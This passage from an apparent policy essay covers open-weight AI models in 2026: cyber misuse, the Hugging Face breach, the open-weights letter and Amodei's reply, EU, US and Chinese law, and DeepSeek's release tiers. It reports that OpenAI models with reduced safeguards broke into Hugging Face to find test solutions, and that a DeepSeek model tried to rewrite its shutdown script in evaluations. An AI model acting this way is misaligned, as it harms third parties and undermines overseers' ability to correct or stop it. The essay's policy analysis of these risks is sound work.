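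There is less evidence about what criminals have done with downloadable models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Jason Baker of the security firm GuidePoint, who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily GLM-5.2 could be made to help them. This is good evidence of interest, but it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 increased the damage they did.

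### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use a language model to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading closed models through their paid services. But the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

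The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed the attack in hours, which the team said would usually take days. The credentials in the log also never left the company.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach, it didn't yet know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own closed models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking ability. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test and went looking for them. Investigators used a downloadable model to help examine the attack.

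Supporters of downloadable models have good reason to cite the Hugging Face case, although GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators because it would work with attack code, and an attacker would value it for the same reason. Closed developers could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This would get around the blocked requests, but the teams would still have to send the stolen credentials to another company. Hugging Face said that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack.

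David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, argued more broadly in posts quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that American developers only make themselves less competitive when they limit their models on tasks that Chinese models will do. This applies the marginal risk argument to the safeguards on closed models. It works for tasks that GLM-5.2 can do equally well. But the best closed models were months ahead at hacking, and the break-in showed what they could do with their safeguards reduced.

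### The letter and Amodei's reply

According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), American officials were considering whether to restrict Chinese downloadable models after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The options included sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation.

On 24 July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other organisations published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Google and OpenAI also signed, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American developer that had declined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website on 27 July.

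The two texts agree on much. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never called for a ban on downloadable models, and described those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using downloadable models would not reduce misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He accepted that published weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control. The letter's signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Both sides wanted targeted measures against unlawful distillation.

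Amodei proposed three measures: tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether downloadable or closed. The first two mainly address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not it publishes the weights. The tests are meant to address misuse.

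The main disagreement is over whether giving everyone access to a capable model helps attackers or defenders more. According to the letter, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and many outside teams will find and fix more weaknesses than one company could. Amodei thought wide access was at least as likely to favor attackers.

The letter's comparison with open source software only partly works. Maintainers can fix a flaw in a program, and users can install the fix. When someone finds a way past a downloadable model's safeguards, the developer can improve its next model, but people can keep using the old one.

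The letter is more convincing about defending ordinary software. A company can use a model to search its own code before criminals see it, and one fix protects everyone who installs it. Over several years, this could leave defenders better off. But in the first months after a release, attackers probably have the advantage, because they need to find only one organisation that hasn't installed the fix.

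The two sides also differ on when to act. The signatories favoured testing, but wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wanted tests before release. Waiting for evidence of harm can be sensible with a closed model, which the developer can still withdraw, but by the time evidence appears, it is too late to withdraw a downloadable one. Amodei therefore has the better argument, as long as the tests come reasonably close to real conditions. AISI's ranges, which have no active defenders, are still some way from that.

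Both positions suit the companies that hold them. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Amodei's export controls would cost it sales in China. Microsoft rents out computing power and hosts other developers' models. Companies such as Replit and Perplexity build products that become more profitable when models get cheaper. Anthropic sells access to closed models and was preparing to go public. Amodei denied wanting protection from competitors, but controls on chips and distillation would slow some of Anthropic's lowest-priced rivals.

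It is harder to explain why Google and OpenAI signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that they depend on the same closed-model business as Anthropic, and The Decoder mentions reports that OpenAI was still lobbying against downloadable models. Signing required little of them and pleased customers and perhaps the White House, so the number of signatories isn't strong evidence that the letter is right about defenders.

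### Biological weapons

Amodei's main example of an advantage for attackers is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. He says defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use.

If he is right, a lag of a few months between closed and downloadable models is much less useful in biology than in cybersecurity. Seven months is long enough to fix a lot of software but too short to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine against an unknown virus. Giving defenders the same model also helps less in biology, because hospitals can't roll out a vaccine as quickly as a software patch.

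The marginal risk is also harder to measure. AISI can let a model attack a simulated network and count the steps, but nobody can safely run an equivalent test with a dangerous virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. A weapon also requires materials, equipment and practical skill. It is uncertain how much a downloadable model would add to what an attacker could already learn, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

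The potential harm is so large that even a small probability of it matters. If a release added a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected death toll would be 1,000. Nobody knows whether the true risk is close to that, which is the best reason for testing a model's biological abilities before its weights are public.

### Filtering, extra training and delay

Moonshot tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before it published the weights. According to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

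Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the model with a version trained without the cuts. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, using the source code and a short hint. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%.

The cuts therefore doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The small effect is not very surprising, since exploiting a program takes many of the same skills as writing one. K3.1 Pro is also K3 with further training, so it probably kept much of what K3 had learned about security. Filtering might do more against biological risks, because a model can be an excellent programmer without knowing much about viruses.

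Filtering training data has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because anyone who wants the missing knowledge back has to supply it. Removing a refusal restores an ability the model already has. But filtering also makes the model less useful to defenders. A team like Hugging Face's could not get the missing ability back for an investigation by proving who it was.

All these figures come from Moonshot's own test, and outsiders can't check its comparison with closed models. Still, developers rarely publish results with and without a safety measure, and Maier suggests asking others to do the same. Moonshot may also have had its own government in mind, since a week earlier China had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

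Moonshot AI launched K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. During such a delay, a developer can still withhold the weights if it finds misuse or if outside experts find problems in testing. A maximum of 12 days is short for that, and Moonshot had committed to the deadline from the start.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because anyone would be able to download it. In its announcement, Meta reports strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured and says the model met its thresholds for release. The announcement contains no safety figures and refers readers to a separate document for detailed results. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so the weights were public before outsiders could read it.

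Extra training may stop casual misuse by people who run the model as Meta released it, and hosts can add their own filters. The training protects much less against someone willing to alter the weights, since AISI describes trained refusals as often easy to reverse. AISI thinks several measures together could reduce the risk meaningfully, though none can guarantee safety.

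## How laws treat open and restricted releases

Moonshot and Meta decided for themselves how thoroughly to test their models before publishing the weights. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models must now by law test them, whatever the licence. Developers of weaker models have fewer legal duties if their licence is open enough.

### What an open source model escapes in Europe

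The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains two exemptions for open source. The first covers AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls this exemption "surprisingly limited" because it leaves out prohibited and high-risk systems. The ranking program is high-risk, so its author must follow the rules even when giving it away under an open source licence.

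The second exemption covers general-purpose models such as DeepSeek-R1. The main rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*, normally requires a developer to keep technical documentation for regulators and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. The developer of a free and open source model is exempt from all three duties. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting owners' opt-outs from AI training, and publish a summary of the content it trained on.

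The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the last two duties remain. A developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already been fairly transparent about the model. But those files show little about the training data or about whether the developer respected copyright. Critics of the Open Source Initiative's definition had made a similar complaint about models with unpublished data.

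The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, though the developer can dispute it. The developer must then notify the Commission and make the model safe and secure, which includes testing it, reducing the risks found and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties apply to open source models too. The exemption exists because openness can replace some of the paperwork about how a model works, but finding out whether the model helps people make weapons still requires a test.

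Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also have a model recalled from the market. A recall could stop a developer and European hosts from offering a downloadable model, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already have.

The EU amended parts of the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks changed passages, shows no changes to the open source exemption as of 27 July.

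### The Commission's licence test

The Commission counts a licence as free and open source only if it lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The table shows how the Commission's guidelines apply to terms that developers have used.

| Licence term | Effect on the exemption | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the notices and credit the developer | Allowed | MIT, Apache 2.0 |
| Release modified versions under the same terms | Allowed | GPL |
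| No commercial use without permission | Disqualifies the model | MiniMax M2.7 |
| Separate licence above a number of users | Disqualifies the model | Llama 3.2 |
| Separate commercial licence for some kinds of use | Disqualifies the model | Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max |
| Ban on specific dangerous uses | Allowed if proportionate and non-discriminatory | Possibly some OpenRAIL licences |

A developer can also lose the exemption by making money from access indirectly. It may sell optional support or a premium version, but it may not offer the model only on its own website and show advertisements there. Requiring users to provide personal data for access also counts as charging, unless the developer uses the data only for security. A developer that collects email addresses for marketing on its download page would therefore lose the exemption, while one that only verifies users' identities might keep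 it.

The Commission is more lenient about use restrictions than the Open Source Initiative, which rejects them all. The Commission accepts narrow terms that prevent significant risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they rest on objective criteria and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on designing biological weapons should pass. MiniMax's ban on "any military purpose" is more doubtful, since it also covers harmless work. Z.ai's security review is meant to promote safety, but it applies only to very large hosts and lets Z.ai decide what to examine, so it would be hard to call objective.

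The guidelines are not entirely consistent on this point, because one of their earlier paragraphs says a licence should allow use without any restrictions beyond attribution and passing on the same terms. A developer that wants to be sure of the exemption would do better to leave out its list of forbidden uses. The guidelines are also only the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the Act differently.

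### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 under the test

DeepSeek-R1 easily passes the licence test. Its MIT licence grants all four rights, and DeepSeek has published the weights and described the architecture. DeepSeek charges for its own service, but using that service is optional.

R1 also appears to fall below the threshold for systemic risk. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is

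training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The later training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to triple the total to reach the threshold. DeepSeek therefore has to provide only the copyright policy and the summary of training content. Because R1 came out before the duties began in August 2025, the Act gives DeepSeek until August 2027 to comply.

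Kimi K3 fails the licence test because large hosts must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The requirement to display the model's name is less of a problem, since the Commission allows attribution. But K3's licence may make no practical difference in Europe, because if K3 passes the systemic-risk threshold, Moonshot would have the same duties even under the MIT licence. With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would pass the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. It probably did, since it used 15.5 trillion for the much smaller Kimi K2.

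The exemption is most useful to developers of smaller models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Switzerland's Apertus. Alibaba and the Apertus team chose Apache 2.0 for other reasons. Having less documentation to write would hardly persuade Moonshot to give up revenue from hosts. The Act therefore gives developers little reason to relax the licences they adopted for their flagships in 2026.

The European Commission's guidelines protect people who fine-tune models. Someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the change is very large, which generally means using more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A hospital that fine-tunes R1 on its notes will use far less than that. Even those who exceed the threshold need to document only their own changes, unless the original model posed a systemic risk.

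### American policy on downloadable models

The American government has relied more on executive policy than on statute. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, supported open source and open-weights models because start-ups could build on them without depending on one supplier, and organisations with sensitive data could run them privately. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It also proposed giving researchers better access to computing power and helping small businesses adopt open models.

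A year later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made officials wonder whether that support should extend to Chinese models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions, and Beijing warned that it would retaliate. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

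Both accusations would have applied equally if Moonshot had kept its weights closed. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee approved in April 2026, would also apply whether or not the copier published its weights. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that a draft would have had the government identify Chinese and Russian offenders and consider sanctions. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) quotes the bill's official purpose, which is to stop foreign adversaries from copying "closed-source, American-owned" models. A Chinese developer that distilled one of Nvidia's downloadable models would apparently not be a target.

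President Trump signed an order in June setting up a voluntary programme in which developers would give the government access to powerful new models for testing for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August officials told the leading companies at a private meeting that the programme would leave out downloadable models, including Chinese ones. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, cited American media reports that the programme would cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though a downloadable model that made a large advance might be reviewed later.

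The programme was not fully voluntary in practice. At the government's request, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners and waited for approval before releasing it broadly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, says this made government approval a formal part of releasing a frontier model. A developer that published its weights under the August exemption would not have had to wait for approval.

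There is a practical case for the exemption. The White House could hardly expect Moonshot to volunteer K3 for inspection, and testing downloadable models only if they were American would put those models at a disadvantage. If downloadable models trail closed ones by several months, the government will also have already seen similar abilities, though in models that the developer could still withdraw or restrict.

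In September, six companies promised internal monitoring and outside audits in another voluntary agreement, a one-page document described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump called the approach "self-policing". By early December a new White House task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year.

### American bills that depend on a model's origin

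The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify and help remove barriers to adopting American open models. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship, safeguards and weapons risks, and compare them with American models on cost and performance. Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), the bill's Republican sponsor, presents it as a way to compete with China and counter security threats from foreign adversaries. His announcement lists no measure that would ban foreign models.

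The bill defines "qualified open models" as models that Americans develop and make available. It excludes models from China and other listed countries, and from companies those countries control. The definition may be hard to apply to mixed cases. Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on outputs from Kimi. An American company could also fine-tune a Chinese model and publish the result as its own.

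A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, five days after its introduction. PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 10152* (2026), lists it as still in committee. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will then control both chambers, so the bill would probably have to be reintroduced.

The China FIREWALL Act is stricter. It would bar Chinese downloadable models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The purchasing rule could affect American products. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Agencies might be unable to buy Cursor because Anysphere downloaded and retrained a Chinese model.

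In a November report, two House committees found that American companies widely use Chinese downloadable models. The committees warned of security risks that ordinary tests might miss, but Uren found the warning vague and applicable to any AI. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and checks that nobody has tampered with the files. Those precautions make sense for an American model too. A model's origin matters more to an agency that fears deliberate hidden behaviour, but a model that runs on the agency's own machines need not send any data to China.

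The committees also wanted the United States to develop better downloadable models of its own. To encourage this, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes giving developers antitrust protection in return for regularly releasing such models.

### How the frontier bills would treat downloadable models

Several other bills would regulate the most capable models. None had become law by early December 2026.

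| Bill | What it would cover | Main requirement or power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Large developers, by computing, revenue and spending | Published safety plans and outside reviews |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Government testing before deployment, and power to block release |
| American AI Security Act | Models that the Commerce Department would specify | Review by the National Security Agency before release |
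| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing and earned an operator at least $500 million in a year | Ability to shut the system down, and government shutdown orders |

These tests concern a model's ability or the money behind it, so a permissive licence apparently would not reduce a developer's obligations. Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act's thresholds are meant to cover developers whose work could cause a catastrophe. The Act could cover a company such as Meta whether or not it published its weights, while a university that fine-tuned Meta's model would probably fall below the thresholds.

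A requirement for approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, suits downloadable models best because it applies while the developer can still withhold the weights. The SAFE AI Act would do this too, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, point out that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Several generations of downloadable models could come out in that time.

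The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The developer of a closed model can at least monitor its use and intervene. If the same rule applied to published weights, Meta might have to pay for a break-in by an agent that someone else had modified and was running on their own machines. That could discourage open releases more than any testing requirement, unless the final bill limited liability for later modifications.

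The AI Kill Switch Act might miss many downloadable models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a revenue test for operators that offer a system to others. A developer earning $600 million a year from a closed model would meet the test, but ten hosts each earning $60 million a year from an equally capable downloadable model would not. Even a host that met the test could shut down only its own copies.

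All these bills would be harder to enforce against foreign developers. An American regulator could make Meta wait for approval, but Moonshot can publish its weights from Beijing without it. The regulator could still act against American companies that host or use the model, and the terms of Moonshot's licence also apply to those companies.

### Contracts that make a release easier to regulate

In *Kimi's Tightrope*, Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, and Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, argue that Moonshot made K3 easier for Washington to restrict by requiring large hosts to sign an agreement. They compare this with a release under a licence such as MIT, which lets an American host download the files and sell access to the model without dealing with the developer.

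Existing American law may protect downloads of AI models from foreign companies. The president can restrict dealings with foreign companies under a 1977 emergency powers law, but Congress later added an exemption for information and informational materials. American courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. Webster and Xu cite Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks downloading a model might count as a transfer of information. He considers it unclear whether courts would let the government prohibit such downloads.

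A signed agreement with Moonshot is much harder to describe as just a transfer of information. The government could sanction Moonshot, and an American host that shared revenue with it would then clearly be doing business with a sanctioned company. Officials could also use the Commerce Department's information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rule, which lets the department block transactions with foreign adversaries on national security grounds.

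Webster and Xu show that a contract makes the government's case easier, but the government may still be able to restrict a model released without one. The ICTS rule defines a transaction broadly enough to include using foreign technology, so officials might try to apply it to an MIT-licensed model as well. Congress could also pass a new law without the exemption for information, though it would still have to respect the constitutional protection of speech.

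Under K3's licence, a large host needs an agreement with Moonshot, but a start-up below the $20 million threshold or a company that runs K3 internally does not. Sanctions could therefore end Moonshot's deals with the biggest American hosts while leaving many other users with their copies.

### China's rules and support for open models

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. These services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert the state. Providers of services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with regulators.

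These duties depend on the service rather than the licence. Moonshot's Kimi chatbot is a public service, but a company that installs K3 for its own engineers isn't offering one. A firm that builds a public app on R1 has to satisfy the regulators itself, even though DeepSeek's MIT licence lets it use the model freely. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers building on another company's model were supposed to choose one already filed with the authorities, which made it difficult to base a public Chinese service on Llama.

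China's content rules can also affect people outside China. A developer may train a model to comply with the rules for its own chatbot, then publish the same weights abroad. This could help explain why users found that DeepSeek-R1 would not discuss Tiananmen Square.

Chinese policy encourages open releases. The State Council, the country's cabinet, supported open source communities in its August 2025 plan for spreading AI through the economy, and encouraged universities to count open source contributions towards students' credits. China's July 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan called for cross-border open source communities. Global Times' *GT Voice: Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* contrasts this approach with the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which it accuses of double standards for promoting American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones.

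The criticism of the American bill is fair, but the state-run newspaper leaves out China's own controls. Besides its content rules, China proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI technology that generates malware. If officials treated publishing weights as an export, the ban could stop a Chinese developer from releasing some models under any licence.

### Licence, capability and country of origin

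Changing one thing about Kimi K3 at a time makes the differences between the three systems easier to see. The American column includes bills that Congress has not passed.

| Change to K3 | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot adopts the MIT licence | Little effect if K3 poses systemic risk | Hosts need no contract, so restrictions are harder to impose | Public services have the same duties |
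| K3 is much less capable | An open licence would now reduce Moonshot's duties | Frontier bills might not cover it, but origin rules still would | Public services have the same duties |
| An American company develops K3 | Little effect, since the developer is still outside the EU | It could qualify for federal support and government use | Public services might have trouble using it |

The EU relaxes documentation requirements for openly licensed models only up to a certain level of capability. This is sensible, because documentation matters less than safety once a model could cause serious harm. However, the EU uses training computation to estimate capability. This is a rough measure, and developers keep finding ways to train stronger models with less computation.

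American policy on downloadable models has depended mostly on their country of origin, though capability matters more in the frontier bills. The August exemption gave developers a reason to publish their models, since it spared them government tests that a comparable closed model might face. An origin rule can help an agency decide which suppliers to trust, but it doesn't show whether an American model is safe to publish.

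China's service rules give a developer no particular reason to choose MIT over a restrictive licence. A Chinese company that wants American customers has a stronger legal reason to choose MIT because of the United States. Hosts there can offer an MIT-licensed model without signing a contract with the company, so US officials have less to block.

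## Open release as a rule of governance

Governments have endorsed openness in several international statements, mostly as a way to share the benefits of AI more widely. But this principle is too general to settle whether Moonshot should publish its next model, or when a regulator should object. People have proposed more specific rules, such as publishing unless there is a reason not to, publishing up to some level of capability, publishing after a delay, and giving selected people access without publishing.

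### Four international statements

The UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote in September 2024. Its member states counted "open artificial intelligence models" among digital public goods, alongside open source software and open data, as long as they respect privacy and do no harm. The states also promised to develop and maintain such goods, but the promise isn't legally binding. The Compact doesn't specify who decides whether a model does harm.

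At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement that AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States and Britain declined to sign. The signatories took on no specific tasks and didn't say which quality comes first when two conflict, as openness and safety do when a model is good at breaking into networks.

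China issued its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025 as a proposal to other countries. The plan recommends cross-border open source communities, partly to make AI easier to obtain, but it doesn't oblige any Chinese company to publish a model. In February, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson had said China was advocating open source to promote "the accessibility of AI services", according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025). China updated its AI safety framework in September 2025, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the new version the country's first authoritative discussion of the risks of published weights. One of those risks is that defects in a base model spread to the models built on it.

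More than 80 countries and international organisations, including China, the United States and Britain, endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration refers to a voluntary charter for the "Democratic Diffusion of AI", which concerns wider access to the resources needed to build and use AI. The declaration commits its endorsers to little, which probably made it easier for the United States and Britain to join.

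These statements can help a ministry defend its budget for public computing or open datasets. They are of little use for judging a release, because they don't define an open model precisely enough. A government could count both DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax M2.7 as open, even though nobody may use M2.7 commercially without permission. The G7's four tiers would supply a definition, but the ministers made those non-binding too.

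### What a usable rule has to settle

A rule on open release has to specify whom it binds, what they must do, what exceptions apply, and who checks compliance. A Swiss law in force since 2024 covers most of this for software. It requires federal authorities to publish the source code of programs they write or commission and let anyone use it without a licence fee, except where security or other people's rights prevent this. Oversight is the weak point, because an authority that does not want to publish is also the first to decide whether an exception applies.

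Each of these questions is harder for AI models, because nobody can recall published weights and a mistake about the exception may be permanent.

### Openness by default

"Openness by default" can mean that governments must leave developers free to publish unless there is good evidence of danger. It can also mean a quite different rule, that developers must publish unless they have a good reason not to.

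American policy has been close to the rule for governments. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting published model weights for now. It wanted the government to collect evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew. The companies that signed the July 2026 letter against "premature restrictions" took a similar view.

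The best argument for this rule is that an office with the power to refuse releases would tend to refuse too often. An official who approves a model that later helps criminals will get the blame, but nobody blames an official for research or a start-up that never happened because of a refusal. The people who lose most from a refusal, such as students and small firms, are also the least able to lobby against it.

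The exception for evidence of harm is hard to apply, because that evidence usually appears only after the weights are released. Defenders of the rule can reasonably reply that testing before release would produce the evidence in time. But someone would then have to decide which test results are bad enough to justify withholding the weights, and this makes openness conditional on capability.

If a law made Anthropic publish Claude Fable 5.2, any host could sell access to it without having paid for the training, and Anthropic would have much less reason to train a successor. A duty to publish makes more sense when the public has paid for the model, as it did for Apertus. Taxpayers who have funded a model shouldn't need permission to use it. Some of the benefit would go to foreign companies, but the same is true of published science.

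A duty to release models openly, even if limited to publicly funded ones, would have to specify the licence and what must be released. Otherwise a developer could keep the training code private, or publish weights on terms like those of Llama 4, which exclude companies based in the European Union. The duty would also need an exception for data that communities gave for a limited purpose, as speakers did for Te Hiku Media.

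### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that open source was an unshakeable principle and that even the strongest models would be open, according to Russian-language accounts quoted in АиФ's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*. That position was close to unconditional openness, but on 3 December the company published conditions for open release.

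The 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models available through a service. It then assigns the new model one of three levels, which *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes.

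| Level | Ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin |

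Suppose the best downloadable model solves 80% of a set of hacking tasks and the best closed model solves 92%. A new DeepSeek model that solves 75% is at L1 for cyberattacks, one that solves 85% is at L2, and one that solves 95% is at L3. A model that reaches L3 in a single area faces the strictest conditions even if it is mediocre at everything else. This is sensible because a model with an average overall score could still be unusually good at biology.

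A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk left after protective measures, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains:

safety margin = red line − remaining risk

Nobody can do this subtraction, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits. Two honest experts could disagree about whether the same test results show a sufficient margin.

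If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). It can also sell access to the model but withhold the weights, because it approves its own service separately from the release of weights.

Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it will test the model without the filters that protect its online service. In an evaluation in November, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of trials without the filters and 12% with them. Testing only the online service would have understated the rate that people running the weights could expect.

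The policy improves on what DeepSeek told the public before. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests when DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. The company may still have run some, since a source had told the South China Morning Post in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* that it carried out such tests internally. Few Chinese developers published safety results. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published results for 3.6%, or about 31.

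The policy binds only DeepSeek, which will review it at least once a year and can rewrite it. Its requirements are fairly clear until somebody has to judge the margin. They set conditions for publishing a model but don't commit DeepSeek to publishing one, so the company could keep an L1 model closed without breaking the policy. This matters because DeepSeek has said, in a guide to how it trains its models, that it wants to promote "technological inclusivity" through openness.

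The levels have the same weakness as marginal risk, since they depend on what other companies release. If Moonshot published a model that solved 90% of the hacking tasks, DeepSeek's 85% model would drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any less dangerous. It would then no longer need a red-line analysis, the only part of the process that measures danger against a fixed standard. DeepSeek could reply that withholding its model would protect nobody, because criminals would use Moonshot's.

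That reply works only if the two models are equally easy to run. A model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3 that ran on one gaming graphics card would be at L1, yet it would give nearly the same ability to many people who couldn't run K3. DeepSeek could fix this by requiring a red-line analysis for any model that makes a serious ability available on much cheaper hardware.

A second difficulty is that one company's caution may send users elsewhere. Inc. Russia points out that customers who must keep their data on their own machines could turn to downloadable models from Alibaba or Moonshot if DeepSeek withheld one. DeepSeek would lose customers, and the risk might barely fall. Still, Alibaba and Tencent have also reduced the hacking abilities of some of their releases, so competition hasn't pushed every company towards less caution. A law covering all developers would deal with the problem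 better than separate company policies, but no country can impose one worldwide.

### Older models on a schedule

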